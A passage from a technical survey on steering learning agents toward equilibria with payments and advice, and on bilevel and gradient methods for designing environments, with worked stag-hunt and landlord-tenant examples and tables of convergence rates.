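Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2026) study the total size of those payments in *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium*, a revision of a 2023 paper. Their designer, whom they call a mediator, knows the game and chooses a target equilibrium. In each of $T$ rounds, the designer announces nonnegative payments, and then the agents play. The designer knows nothing about how the agents learn except that each agent's regret, counting payments, stays below a known bound $R(T)$ that grows more slowly than $T$.

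The designer wants both the average payment per round and the "directness gap" to tend to zero. The directness gap is the sum of the absolute differences between how often each outcome occurs and how often it should occur. If the agents hunt together in 97% of rounds, the gap is 0.06, because this target outcome occurs 3 percentage points too rarely and the other outcomes together occur 3 points too often.

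In the stag hunt, promising 3 achieves both goals. An agent loses at least 1 each time it gathers, so the number of times it gathers can't exceed its regret. Suppose each agent's regret after $T$ rounds is at most $8\sqrt{T}$. After 10,000 rounds, each agent has gathered at most 800 times, and the designer has paid each agent at most 2,400, or 0.24 per round. After 100 million rounds, the average payment to each agent is at most 0.0024 per round.

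This works so well because an agent that leaves the hunt loses a full point. In other equilibria, an agent may be indifferent between staying and leaving, so Zhang and colleagues add a small bonus $\alpha$ for following the target. With rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1, agent $i$ receives

$$p_i = \begin{cases} \alpha & \text{if everyone follows the target} \\ 1 + \alpha & \text{if agent } i \text{ follows it and someone else doesn't} \\ 0 & \text{if agent } i \text{ doesn't follow it} \end{cases}$$

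The target action then beats every other action by at least $\alpha$. A larger bonus makes the agents comply sooner, but the designer must pay it in every round, even after they comply. For $n$ agents, the best compromise in the proof is $\alpha = \sqrt{\varepsilon}$ with $\varepsilon = 4nR(T)/T$, which keeps both the average payment to each agent and the directness gap below $2\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. If regret grows like $\sqrt{T}$, that bound shrinks like $T^{-1/4}$.

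For two agents that learn as fast as those above, the formula gives a weaker guarantee than the direct calculation. It allows up to 28% of rounds to miss the target after 10,000 rounds, and 2.8% after 100 million. The corresponding limits on payments are 2.8 and 0.28 stag hunt points per agent per round. A designer whose target gives every agent a clear reason to stay should therefore calculate the limits directly from that fact instead of using the general formula.

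### Why a fixed total budget fails

The average payment can tend to zero while the total keeps growing, and Zhang and colleagues prove that the total must be allowed to grow. Suppose the designer of the stag hunt has 1,000 to spend in total. The agents could both gather unless the current round's payments would make one of them prefer to hunt alone, in which case that agent hunts alone and takes the money.

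Each such round costs the designer more than 2, so fewer than 500 can occur. In all other rounds both agents gather, and neither could have gained by hunting alone. The agents' total regret therefore stays below a fixed number, so they count as no-regret learners even though they gather forever.

These agents resemble the tenant in the previous section who refused low offers. Real learning programs are unlikely to behave this way, but a designer who relies only on the no-regret property can't rule it out.

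### What the designer needs to see

In a one-shot game, the designer can see everything relevant by watching the agents' actions. In many longer games, agents move in turn and know different things, so an agent's strategy includes what it would do in situations that never arise. Zhang and colleagues distinguish between "full feedback", where the designer sees the agents' complete strategies, and "trajectory feedback", where it sees only what happens.

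With full feedback, the designer can compensate each agent for the others' departures from the target, so that the agent faces the same choice as if everyone else had complied. In the stag hunt, an agent whose partner gathers earns 0 by hunting and 2 by gathering. Had the partner hunted, it would have earned 5 and 4. Full compensation is therefore 5 for hunting and 2 for gathering. Subtracting 2 from both leaves the agent's choice unchanged and gives the promise of 3 for hunting alone.

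With trajectory feedback, no fixed cap on payments is high enough for every game. The proof uses a longer stag hunt with $n$ agents. There are $n + 1$ equally likely situations, and the agents can't tell them apart when they act:

- In $n$ of them, a single agent makes a choice. It earns 1/2 for gathering and 0 for hunting.
- In the other, the agents choose in turn, starting with a random one. If all of them hunt, each earns 1. If anyone gathers, the game ends and everyone gets 0.

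Suppose everyone currently gathers, although hunting is the better equilibrium. The designer could pay an agent for hunting when it is on its own, but agents are on their own just as often when everyone hunts, so the payments would never stop. The alternative is to pay an agent that starts the group hunt when the next agent does not join. This happens with probability only $1/(n(n+1))$, while hunting lowers the agent's reward by $1/(2(n+1))$ on average, so the payment must be more than $n/2$. With 100 agents, that is over 50 times the largest reward in the game.

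Zhang and colleagues get around this by letting the largest payment grow with $T$. The designer pays $\alpha$ to every agent if all comply, and a large amount $P$ to each compliant agent if another agent doesn't. When regret grows like $\sqrt{T}$, $P$ grows like $T^{1/8}$. The impossibility result does not settle whether a large enough fixed cap would work in any particular game.

### Mixed equilibria and advice

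Payments alone may not be enough to steer agents to an equilibrium that requires them to randomise. In Zhang and colleagues' example, two agents each choose A or B. Both earn 1 if their choices match and −1 if they don't, and the designer wants them to match as rarely as possible. In the best equilibrium for the designer, both agents toss a fair coin. But the agents can always settle on A together. To make a mismatch stable, the designer would have to pay each agent at least 2 in every round, because either could gain 2 by switching.

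The problem disappears if the designer can give advice. The designer tosses a coin for each agent and privately recommends A or B. Neither agent can gain by ignoring its recommendation, because the other agent is equally likely to choose either action. Following the recommendation is a single definite action, which the designer can reward with the small bonus.

With advice, the designer can steer agents to any Bayes-correlated equilibrium, a way of making recommendations that each agent is willing to follow if the others do. The shop that recommended products to its customers gave this kind of advice too, but it had to assume that customers would follow it, whereas here the agents learn to.

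Advice also lets a designer start steering before it has worked out the best target. The designer runs its own learning algorithm to improve its recommendations while it steers. Payments, the directness gap, and the designer's shortfall against the best equilibrium all shrink like $T^{-1/6}$. This version works even when the designer doesn't know which alternative strategies the agents are considering.

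### The rates in numbers

The table assumes that each agent's regret grows like $\sqrt{T}$ and leaves out constants.

| Task | What the designer must see | Average payment | Directness gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known target, one-shot game | Actions | $T^{-1/4}$ | $T^{-1/4}$ |
| Known target, longer game | Complete plans | $T^{-1/4}$ | $T^{-1/4}$ |
| Known target, longer game | Only what happens | $T^{-1/8}$ | $T^{-1/4}$ |
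| Target computed along the way | Complete plans, or actions in a one-shot game | $T^{-1/6}$ | $T^{-1/6}$ |

For the third row, the paper's introduction gives $T^{-1/8}$ for both quantities, but the theorem proves the faster rate for the directness gap.

| Rate | 10,000 rounds | 100 million rounds |
|---|---|---|
| $T^{-1/4}$ | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| $T^{-1/6}$ | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| $T^{-1/8}$ | 0.32 | 0.10 |

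At the slowest rate, a designer needs 100 million rounds to make the progress that the fastest rate allows in 10,000. The constants in the bounds increase the number of rounds further. With trajectory feedback, the bound on the average payment is $8\sqrt{|Z|}\,T^{-1/8}$, where $|Z|$ is the number of ways the game can end. For a game with 16 endings, the bound falls to a tenth of the largest reward only after about $10^{20}$ rounds.

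In experiments, steering was much faster than the bounds guarantee. Zhang and colleagues tested the trajectory method on several small games, including three-player poker with a tiny deck and a game in which two drivers compete for passengers. The theoretical settings were too extreme to use, so they fixed $P$ and adjusted $\alpha$ according to the agents' current distance from the target. A $P$ of 8 or less was usually enough to bring the agents exactly to the target in a finite number of rounds. Larger payments worked faster but cost more. These agents all used the same well-behaved learning algorithm, whereas the bounds also cover agents that resist steering as much as their regret allows.

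### Agents that update from their current policy

Huang and colleagues make a different assumption about how agents learn. A "Markovian" agent chooses its next policy using only its current policy and the current rewards, including the designer's payments $u_t$:

$$\pi_{t+1} \sim f(\,\cdot \mid \pi_t,\, r + u_t)$$

The learning rule $f$ may involve chance. One example of a learning rule is natural policy gradient, which multiplies the odds of one action against another by $e^{\eta d}$, where $d$ is the difference in their expected rewards and $\eta$ is the learning rate.

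Suppose both agents in the stag hunt start by hunting half the time and have a learning rate of 1. Hunting is worth 0.5 less than gathering, so the probability of hunting falls to 38% after one step. If the designer promises to pay 3 to an agent that hunts alone, hunting is worth 1 more than gathering and the probability rises to 73% instead. It passes 99% after five steps, and the designer's expected payments total about 3.75. With a learning rate of 0.5, the agents need ten steps and the expected payments total about 6.75. The designer pays more for slower learners because they spend longer in the stage where one agent often hunts alone.

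Learning rates therefore matter a lot to the designer, who often won't know them. Huang and colleagues also assume that the designer can't reset the agents and try again. A government that subsidises a new technology, for example, gets only one attempt with a given population. But the designer has a list $F$ of candidate learning rules that includes the true one, and can simulate each rule beforehand as often as it likes.

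### Planning for every candidate at once

The designer looks for a steering strategy $\psi$ that does well on average over the candidates:

$$\max_{\psi}\; \frac{1}{|F|} \sum_{f \in F} \mathbb{E}_{\psi, f}\!\left[ \beta\, G(\pi_{T+1}) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} C(\pi_t, u_t) \right]$$

$G$ measures how good the agents' final policies are for the designer, $C$ is the expected payment at each step, and $\beta$ sets the weight of $G$ relative to $C$. The strategy can use everything that has happened so far, so it can adapt as the agents' behavior reveals how they learn.

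A small average shortfall limits the shortfall under each candidate, because shortfalls can't be negative. If the average over ten candidates is at most 0.001, for example, no single shortfall can exceed 0.01. Huang and colleagues use this to prove that a large enough $\beta$ keeps the shortfall small under every candidate, as long as some strategy can achieve that. The solution is also Pareto optimal, meaning that no other strategy improves the cost or the result for one candidate without making something else worse.

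The theoretical $\beta$ is very conservative. It is 100,000 for one known learning rule, two agents, 500 steps, payments of at most 1 and a permitted extra shortfall of 0.01, whereas values of 20 and 70 were enough in the stag hunt experiments.

Strategies that depend on the whole history are hard to compute because the number of possible histories grows exponentially. If there are only a few candidate learning rules, the designer can replace the history with the agents' current policies and its belief, which is a probability for each candidate. Suppose the learning rate varies from step to step with a standard deviation of 0.3, and its average is either 0.7 or 1.0, so a single probability describes the belief. If the designer starts at 50–50 and infers a learning rate of 1.0 from the first step, its belief in the faster rule rises to 62%, and after five such steps it reaches 92%.

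Huang and colleagues tested these two candidates in the stag hunt, averaging over 25 starting points. They counted a run as a success if its final result was within 0.01 of the best possible.

| Strategy | Success, slow learners | Cost, slow learners | Success, fast learners | Cost, fast learners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned for slow learners | 99% | 10.6 | 100% | 8.2 |
| Planned for fast learners | 13% | 7.6 | 100% | 5.6 |
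| Uses beliefs | 87% | 10.5 | 99% | 6.1 |

A designer who wrongly assumes that the agents learn fast pays too little and usually fails. The belief-based strategy avoids most of the overpayment to fast learners, but it misses the goal with slow learners 13% of the time, compared with 1% for the strategy planned for slow learners. A designer who cares much more about success than cost might plan for slow learners instead.

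### Exploring first when there are many candidates

Beliefs are hard to track when there are many candidate models of how the agents learn, so Huang and colleagues split the available time in two. The designer first chooses the payments that best reveal which model is right, then picks the most likely one and steers as if it were certainly right.

They tested this with ten agents, where the designer gains only if all ten choose the same action. Near-perfect compliance matters because even if each agent complies 99% of the time, all ten comply together only 90% of the time. Some agents are "avaricious", meaning that they learn more slowly when payments exceed a threshold, which prolongs the payments. Each agent has one of two thresholds or none, so there are $3^{10} = 59,049$ candidate combinations.

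An avaricious agent behaves normally until payments pass its threshold, so the designer can't identify avaricious agents with small payments and has to spend more to find them. Payments chosen to identify the agents' types did so almost perfectly within 30 steps, while random payments took more than 300. When the designer used 30 of the 500 steps for this exploration, the final results and costs were close to those of a designer who knew the types from the start. Exploring with random payments for the same 30 steps led to much worse results.

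A designer can sometimes steer agents without seeing their policies. In a grid version of the stag hunt, the agents were neural networks with thousands of parameters, and the designer saw only their recent movements. A trained steering strategy still led the agents to learn to chase the stag together, instead of going for hares as they did without steering.

### Which assumption fits which agents

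The no-regret assumption is most credible for software that plays many quick rounds, such as automated bidders in online auctions. Standard algorithms have regret guarantees, and the designer doesn't need to know which one an agent uses. The guarantees apply to averages over a long period, so they are little help to a designer with only a few hundred rounds.

People are less likely to fit this assumption. Huang and colleagues point out that keeping regret low typically means processing the whole history carefully, whereas people rely disproportionately on recent experience. Markovian rules describe this behaviour better, and they also cover many popular learning programs that have no regret guarantee. But the designer has to list the possible learning rules in advance, and none of the guarantees apply if the true rule isn't on the list.

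The two groups overlap. Multiplicative weights with a small enough learning rate is a no-regret method, and its next policy depends only on its current policy and the latest rewards. A designer who knows that agents use it could choose either approach, depending on whether the average behaviour or the final policy matters more. Huang and colleagues also allow final policies that aren't equilibria, but the agents would start to drift away from those when the payments stopped.

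Agents that look ahead together fit neither assumption. If the promised payment for hunting alone is 3, two agents who take turns gathering earn an average of 3.5 each, less than the 5 they each get from hunting together. If the promised payment is more than 6, they earn more by taking turns. A no-regret agent wouldn't take turns, because it could gain a point by hunting whenever it was its turn to gather, but two patient people might. The trajectory method is especially vulnerable to this because its promised payments grow with $T$.

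### Steering agents whose payoffs are unknown

So far the designer has known what hunting and gathering are worth to the agents. As the previous section explained, a designer without this knowledge couldn't be sure of steering a no-regret agent in *Learning to Steer Learners in Games*. In *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games*, Yorulmaz and Başar (2026) make steering possible without it by letting the designer pay the agents and by assuming more about how they learn. Their method also works in longer games with trajectory feedback.

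Suppose the designer wants to know how much an agent loses by hunting while the other gathers. The true answer is 2, but the designer knows only that it is between 0 and 5. The method works as follows:

1. Pay the other agent so much for gathering that it almost always gathers. The paper uses twice the range of rewards, which is 10 here.
2. Offer the first agent 1.25 for hunting for a fixed number of rounds, then 3.75 for another block of rounds.
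3. If the agent hunts at least three-quarters of the time, conclude that the offer was roughly enough. If it hunts at most a quarter of the time, conclude that it was not. Otherwise, draw no conclusion.
4. Narrow the range, allowing for some error, and repeat with new offers.

Here, the agent mostly gathers at 1.25 and mostly hunts at 3.75, so the range shrinks to about 1–4. The landlord in the earlier example could use a single offer at the midpoint because the tenant always answered exactly. But a learning agent is nearly indifferent to an offer close to its threshold, so the designer may learn nothing from its choices there. With two separate offers, at least one is always far enough from the threshold for the agent's preference to be clear.

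Learning all the payoff differences to within $\varepsilon$ takes about $1/\varepsilon^2$ rounds, and in the worst case no method can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors. The constants are large, though. Even with the smallest regret constants the analysis allows, the first pair of tests takes 18,432 rounds, and the designer pays the other agent 10 in almost all of them. The stag hunt requires eight searches, each with several pairs of tests. In longer games, the number of searches can grow exponentially with the size of the game, and situations that rarely arise take longer to test.

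The full algorithm, Learn-Compute-Steer, uses about $T^{3/4}$ of the $T$ rounds for these tests. In the rest, it gives the agents recommendations, which it improves as its estimates get better, and pays them to follow these. The directness gap and the designer's shortfall against the best equilibrium shrink like $T^{-1/4}$, and average payments shrink like $T^{-1/8}$, up to logarithmic factors. Zhang and colleagues had left open whether a designer could compute the target while steering a longer game with trajectory feedback, and the algorithm shows that this is possible under the stronger assumption.

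That assumption is that agents have no regret within each "context". The designer labels every test with a new context, and the agents keep separate learning records for each label. Without separate records, an agent that had gained a lot in one test could behave badly in the next and still have no regret overall, so its choices would no longer reveal its preferences. It is easy to build a program that keeps such records, but a person who had just been paid to gather for 9,000 rounds would be unlikely to treat the next test as separate. Yorulmaz and Başar say that weakening this assumption is an important direction for future work.

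The guarantee is also of little use for short periods. With 10,000 rounds, only 1,000 go to learning, too few to finish even one test of the kind described above. With 100 million rounds, a million go to learning, or 1% of the total.

The experiments ran for tens of thousands of rounds. One used a stag hunt with different payoffs but the same two-thirds tipping point. The agents learned to follow recommendations after the first few updates, but the recommendations took much longer to settle on hunting. In two-player poker with a tiny deck, payments and both gaps fell over 50,000 steering rounds.

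### Steering a large population

A city that wants to influence traffic can't plan for every driver separately. Researchers simplify such problems with mean-field games, which have many interchangeable agents whose rewards depend on how the population is distributed over states and actions.

*Steering No-Regret Agents in MFGs under Model Uncertainty* (Widmer, Huang and He, 2025) studies a designer that doesn't know how actions affect states in such a game. In each round, the designer sees the population's distribution and the path of one randomly chosen agent. Because it doesn't know which distributions are achievable, it is optimistic, like the designer in AfOCL, and aims for the policy that would be best under the most favourable model consistent with the data. It then gives agents rewards that depend on how far the population is from that policy.

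The target changes as the designer learns, and an ordinary no-regret agent that did well under the old target could ignore the new one for a long time without building up regret. Widmer and colleagues therefore require agents to have low regret over every stretch of consecutive rounds, which simple gradient-based learning rules can achieve. Their designer also changes the target rarely, at most 53 times in 100 million rounds if each agent chooses once per round between two actions.

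With such learners, the designer's average shortfall shrinks like $T^{-1/4}$. If the agents have no rewards of their own, average payments shrink at the same rate.

If the agents have their own rewards, payments may have to continue forever, because the designer's preferred outcome may not be an equilibrium. Suppose the designer of the stag hunt wanted one agent to hunt while the other gathered. The hunter could gain 2 by switching and the gatherer could gain 1, so the designer would have to pay them those amounts in every round.

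Widmer and colleagues therefore compare the designer's spending with a baseline that tops up every agent to the highest possible reward. They prove that the average excess over this baseline tends to zero. However, the baseline can pay more than necessary. In the two-agent example, it would pay 5 to the lone hunter and 1 to the gatherer, twice what they need. If the target were for both to gather, the baseline would pay each of them 3 forever, although that outcome needs no payments. Widmer and colleagues acknowledge that other baselines could be cheaper.

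The model also assumes that an agent's movement from state to state doesn't depend on the other agents. For example, crowding on a road can lower a driver's reward but can't make the driver arrive later.

A designer may instead want to fix the rules once and let the population settle. *Scalable Neural Incentive Design with Parameterized Mean-Field Approximation* shows how much the designer can lose by calculating those rules for an infinite population and applying them to $N$ agents. If rewards and transitions vary smoothly with the population's distribution, the loss is at most on the order of $1/\sqrt{N}$, so the bound for 10,000 agents is a tenth of the bound for 100. The same rate holds for a class of repeated auctions, even though a tiny change in the bids can change who wins.

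## Optimising environments too large to enumerate

A city that sets the toll on each of 25 roads, with ten possible levels for each, has $10^{25}$ combinations and can't test them one by one. The usual alternative is to start with one design, work out which small adjustments would improve it, make them, and repeat. Engineers train neural networks with millions of parameters this way. The method is harder to use in environment design because the agent reacts to the adjustments.

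### A search inside a search

Let $x$ be the list of numbers the designer can adjust, such as tolls, bonuses or transition probabilities. The designer solves

$$\max_x F(x) = V_D^{\pi_x,\,x} \quad \text{where} \quad \pi_x \in \arg\max_\pi V_A^{\pi,\,x}$$

Researchers call this a bilevel problem, with the designer's search over $x$ as the outer level and the agent's search for a best response as the inner level. It is the Stackelberg problem from the first section with continuous settings instead of a list. Each time the designer changes $x$, the agent has to find a new best response. If the agent is a neural network that takes an hour to train, 10,000 outer steps would take more than a year.

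### Why the payoff jumps

The landlord and tenant from earlier show the second difficulty. Full heating costs £20 a week and the tenant's threshold is £5.30, so an offer of $x$ saves the landlord $20 - x$ if $x$ is at least 5.30 and nothing otherwise.

Suppose the landlord follows the slope of this function. Below £5.30 the slope is zero, so a landlord who starts at £4 cannot tell from it that a higher offer would help. Above £5.30 the slope is −1, so the landlord keeps cutting the offer until it falls below £5.30, and the saving drops from £14.70 to zero.

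An MDP can have a threshold like this wherever the agent's best policy changes. Ben-Porat and colleagues point out that two almost identical sets of bonuses can give the designer arbitrarily different returns. They conclude that conventional bilevel methods don't suit their problem, so they developed the budgeted algorithms described earlier.

### An agent that chooses softly

The jump disappears if the tenant's choice changes gradually. Suppose the tenant accepts with probability

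$$P(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(x - 5.30)/\lambda}}$$

where $\lambda$ measures how soft the choice is. An agent with an entropy bonus of weight $\lambda$ behaves this way in every state, choosing action $a$ with probability proportional to $\exp(Q_A(s,a)/\lambda)$. The landlord's expected saving is now $(20 - x)P(x)$, which has a useful slope if $\lambda$ is large enough.

| Softness $\lambda$ | Best offer to the soft tenant | Excess over £5.30 | Slope at an offer of £4 |
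|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £7.72 | £2.42 | 2.48 |
| 0.1 | £5.79 | £0.49 | 0.0004 |
| 0.01 | £5.37 | £0.07 | about $10^{-53}$ |

If the real tenant always responds exactly, the excess is wasted. A large $\lambda$ therefore gives the landlord a clear direction for changing the offer, but leads to the wrong one. Lowering $\lambda$ brings the result close to the right offer but leaves almost no direction to follow. The landlord can start with a large $\lambda$ and lower it as the search nears the right offer.

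*Automated Design of Affine Maximizer Mechanisms in Dynamic Settings* (2024) uses the same technique in mechanism design, and cites a proof that the inner solution approaches the exact one exponentially fast as the regularisation shrinks. The designer's error can shrink more slowly. In the table, making $\lambda$ ten times smaller cuts the excess only five- to sevenfold, because the landlord wants to pay as little as possible and so moves towards the tie, where the regularisation has the most effect.

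Softness can also describe the agent realistically, and then it causes no bias. In *Environment Design for Biased Decision Makers*, Yu and Ho (2022) drop the assumption that the agent is rational and build models of biased decisions into the design problem. Ben-Porat and colleagues note that bounded rationality also makes the optimisation continuous. Yu and Ho tested their algorithms in simulations and on workers recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Most of the other experiments in this section use only simulated agents.

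The designer still has to get the degree of softness right. If the tenant's $\lambda$ is 1, an offer of £7.72 saves the landlord £11.28 on average. A landlord who assumes it is 0.01 offers £5.37, which the tenant refuses almost half the time, and saves only about £7.60 on average. But *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) shows that treating a nearly rational agent as fully rational reduces the designer's payoff only slightly, provided the design isn't on the boundary where the agent's best response changes.

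### The gradient and what it costs

With many parameters, the designer needs the slope in every direction at once, called the gradient. Changing $x$ affects the designer's return directly and also through the agent's behaviour. For a soft agent, the second effect has a simple form. If $A_A(s,a) = Q_A(s,a) - V_A(s)$ is the agent's advantage from taking action $a$, then

$$\frac{d\pi_x(a \mid s)}{dx} = \frac{1}{\lambda}\,\pi_x(a \mid s)\,\partial_x A_A(s,a)$$

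where $\partial_x$ means the rate of change with the policy held fixed. An action becomes more likely if the change in $x$ improves it by more than the average action. Thoma and colleagues use this to write the designer's gradient as

$$\frac{dF}{dx} = \mathbb{E}\sum_t \gamma^t \left[ \frac{dr_D}{dx} + \frac{d \log p_x(s_t \mid s_{t-1}, a_{t-1})}{dx}\, V_D(s_t) + \frac{1}{\lambda}\,\partial_x A_A(s_t,a_t)\, Q_D(s_t,a_t) \right]$$

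For $t = 0$, the second term uses the distribution of starting states.

The first term is the direct change in the designer's reward, such as the cost of paying a larger bonus. It is easy to estimate because the designer knows its own payments and only has to observe which states the agent visits. The second term is the value to the designer of sending the agent to different states. For this term, the designer has to know how its settings affect the transition probabilities and estimate its own value from each state.

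The third term, the agent's reaction, usually takes the most work to estimate. To estimate $\partial_x A_A$, the designer runs extra trajectories, which average about 100 steps if $\gamma = 0.99$. If the design changes only bonuses, the designer doesn't need the agent's own rewards, because those don't depend on $x$. If it changes transitions, the designer also needs the agent's value in each state, and would use the reward estimates of Kusaka and colleagues to calculate it. The factor $1/\lambda$ also multiplies any noise, by 1,000 if $\lambda$ is 0.001.

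For the landlord, the first term is $-P$, since each extra pound offered costs a pound whenever the tenant accepts. The third term is $(20-x)P(1-P)/\lambda$. At £4 with $\lambda = 1$, these are −0.21 and 2.69, which add up to the 2.48 in the table. A landlord who ignored the tenant's reaction would lower the offer instead of raising it.

### Following the gradient from observed behaviour

Thoma and colleagues' algorithm, Hyper Policy Gradient Descent (HPGD), estimates this gradient from trajectories. In each round, the algorithm:

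1. Draws a context, such as a type of agent or the weather, and lets the agent train under the current design.
2. Samples the trained agent's behaviour and estimates the gradient from it.
3. Moves the design a small step in the direction that improves the designer's objective.

The agent may use any learning method that gets close enough to its best response. After $T$ rounds, the expected squared size of the gradient is $O(1/\sqrt{T})$, so halving this bound takes four times as many rounds. This rate holds only if the agent's error also shrinks like $1/\sqrt{T}$.

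A designer who controls the agent's training can save computation by usually stopping it early and occasionally letting it run much longer. With suitable weights, the gradient estimates are noisier but have the same average as if every run had been long. For an accuracy level $K$, this cuts the expected number of training steps from about $K2^K$ to $K^2$. Ignoring constants, that is a drop from 10,240 to 100 when $K = 10$.

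The first experiment used a grid of four rooms in which the agent heads for one of two equally likely goals. The designer wanted the agent to pass through a marked cell and could add penalties to other cells, at a cost. Small penalties were enough for one goal, because the shortest route to it already went through the room containing that cell, but the other goal required blocking a corridor.

HPGD was compared with two baselines. One adapted the method from *Adaptive Model Design for Markov Decision Process* (2022), which calculates the gradient exactly from a full model of the environment. The other was a "zeroth-order" method, which tries slightly different designs and compares the results. In the setting Thoma and colleagues highlight, HPGD scored 0.91, against 0.58 for the exact method and 0.59 for the zeroth-order one. The baselines converged on small penalties and never diverted the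 agent from the second goal's usual route. HPGD escaped this local optimum after about 5,000 steps, apparently because its gradient estimates were noisy.

Thoma and colleagues tried nine combinations of softness and penalty, and HPGD was clearly ahead in only two. The exact method beat it by 0.03–0.12 in five, and they tied in the other two. HPGD's main advantage is that it needs much less information. When a full model is available, it would make sense to run both methods and keep the better design.

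In the second experiment, the designer set an income tax and separate sales taxes on three goods for two simulated groups of households with different tastes. HPGD raised social welfare by about 25% and converged faster than the zeroth-order method, which eventually reached a similar score but didn't set different rates for different goods. Both experiments tested each design on the same kinds of simulated agent used to optimise it, so they don't show how the taxes would work on households that learn differently or have other tastes.

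### Agents with neural-network policies

The softmax formula above is exact if the agent can represent any policy, but a neural network usually can't. The general formula for how its parameters $\theta$ respond to the design is

$$\frac{d\theta}{dx} = -\left[\nabla^2_{\theta} V_A\right]^{-1} \nabla^2_{\theta x} V_A$$

The matrix in brackets, the Hessian, has one entry for every pair of parameters. For a network with a million parameters, that is a trillion entries, which take up about 4 terabytes in single precision. The designer also has to invert the matrix.

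Penalty methods avoid this by training a second agent that also cares slightly about the designer's return. The first agent maximises $V_A$ and the second maximises $V_A + \sigma V_D$, where $\sigma$ is small. Writing $\pi$ and $\pi_\sigma$ for their policies, the gradient is approximately

$$\frac{dF}{dx} \approx \partial_x V_D^{\pi_\sigma} + \frac{\partial_x V_A^{\pi_\sigma} - \partial_x V_A^{\pi}}{\sigma}$$

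*Principled Penalty-based Methods for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning and RLHF* (2024) develops this approach for designs that can change both rewards and transitions.

In the landlord's case with $\lambda = 1$ and an offer of £4, the ordinary tenant accepts 21.4% of the time, and a tenant who also values 1% of the landlord's saving accepts 24.2%. The formula then gives a slope of 2.57, close to the true 2.48, but with $\sigma = 0.1$ it gives 3.03.

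The second tenant doesn't exist, though, so the landlord would have to simulate one. Penalty methods therefore suit a designer who trains the agent or has a good model of it, and are less useful to a designer who can only observe it.

### How many interactions the designer needs

A smaller $\sigma$ reduces the bias but magnifies the noise, because the designer divides a small difference by a small number. To estimate the slope with a standard error of 0.1, the landlord needs about 3,700 answers from each tenant if $\sigma = 0.1$ and about 350,000 if $\sigma = 0.01$.

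This trade-off determines the rate that Gaur, Singh and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Sample Complexity Bounds of Bilevel Reinforcement Learning*. To reduce the expected squared gradient to $\varepsilon$, the squared bias must be about $\sigma^2 = \varepsilon$. The sampling error is about $1/(\sigma^2 B)$ for a batch of $B$ trajectories, so $B$ must be about $1/\varepsilon^2$. With about $1/\varepsilon$ outer steps, the total number of trajectories is about $1/\varepsilon^3$, up to logarithmic factors. They present this as the first such bound for continuous states and actions. An earlier bound by Yang, Gao and Yuan covered finite environments.

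Two papers from 2026 improve the rate to $1/\varepsilon^2$. *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity* (Saxena, Gaur and Aggarwal, 2026) returns to the softmax formula and uses it as an approximation for agents that can't follow it exactly. This removes $\sigma$, so batches of about $1/\varepsilon$ are enough. Some error remains if the agent's network is too limited.

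Gaur, Saxena and Aggarwal's *Improved Sample Complexity Analysis For First Order Bilevel Reinforcement Learning* (November 2026) keeps the pair of agents but evaluates both on the same trajectories, with suitable weights, so most of the noise cancels. If the landlord reweighted one set of answers, about 2,400 answers would be enough for $\sigma = 0.01$, instead of 350,000 from each tenant. The method also updates the design, the agents and the value estimates together, so the agent doesn't have to retrain from scratch after every change.

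The table ignores constants and logarithmic factors.

| Result | States | Rate | Interactions for $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | Interactions for $\varepsilon = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang, Gao and Yuan (2025) | Finite | $\varepsilon^{-3.5}$ | 3,200 | 10,000,000 |
| Gaur and colleagues (2025) | Continuous | $\varepsilon^{-3}$ | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Saxena and colleagues (2026) | Continuous | $\varepsilon^{-2}$ | 100 | 10,000 |
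| Gaur and colleagues (2026) | Continuous, with finitely many actions | $\varepsilon^{-2}$ | 100 | 10,000 |

These guarantees are weaker than the sample complexity defined in the first section, because a design with a small gradient isn't necessarily close to the best. With $\lambda = 0.01$, an offer of £4 has a slope of about $10^{-53}$ and passes any test for a small gradient, but it saves the landlord nothing.

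The proofs also rely on assumptions about how the agent learns. The 2025 result from Gaur and colleagues and the one from Saxena and colleagues both assume the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, which implies that learning can stall only at an optimum. The 2025 paper imposes it on a combination of both parties' objectives, and Saxena and colleagues impose it only on the agent's. The November paper gives a counterexample in which learning with a smooth policy stalls at a suboptimal point. It replaces the condition with a strong enough penalty on departures from a fixed reference policy, so its guarantee applies to an agent that stays fairly close to that policy. Saxena and colleagues also assume that the agent's response changes smoothly with the design, since otherwise the gradient wouldn't be very informative.

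In all three papers, the designer changes only rewards. Their main application is learning a reward function from human comparisons, where the designer also trains the agent. A shopkeeper who moves shelves can't rely on these rates, because moving shelves changes the transitions.

The November paper's experiments are small. In a constructed problem with two actions, the average squared gradient fell roughly as predicted over ten runs. On a simulated two-legged walker, the method earned higher average returns than an adapted version of the 2025 method over five runs. Both experiments used only agents that the designer had trained.

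### Treating the environment as a second decision-maker

A designer can adjust transition probabilities gradually, but a wall is either present or absent. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to Design Games*, studied both kinds of change in mazes where the agent tries to reach the exit quickly and the designer tries to delay it.

For gradual changes, they swap the roles of agent and environment. The "state" becomes the agent's current position and chosen action, the environment's "action" is the agent's next position, and its "policy" is the transition model. The designer can then improve the transition model with the same policy-gradient methods that train agents. The resulting gradient has the same form as the second term in Thoma and colleagues' formula and leaves out the agent's reaction. For very small adjustments, this omission is harmless when the designer's and agent's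 interests are either shared or exactly opposed.

In a 5×5 maze, the designer had a total blocking probability of 1 to distribute, with at most 0.5 in any cell. The best design puts 0.5 in each of the two cells next to the start or the exit, and the method found such a design. It came close to this design after about 100 rounds against an agent that was learning, and after about 300 against an agent that always took the best route.

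With solid walls, an 8×8 maze has $2^{62}$ possible layouts, or about 4.6 quintillion, including those with no way through. Zhang and colleagues train a neural network to place walls one at a time and reward it when the agent takes longer. (PAIRED later rewarded a similar generator for the agent's regret instead.)

This smooths the designer's choice instead of the agent's. Suppose a wall would lengthen the agent's route from 8 steps to 14. If the generator places the wall with probability $q$, the average route is $8 + 6q$ steps, which rises steadily with $q$. The generator can therefore learn from gradual changes in $q$, and the smoothing causes no lasting bias because the best value of $q$ is exactly 1.

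Zhang and colleagues ran the generator against four agents on mazes from 5×5 to 8×8:

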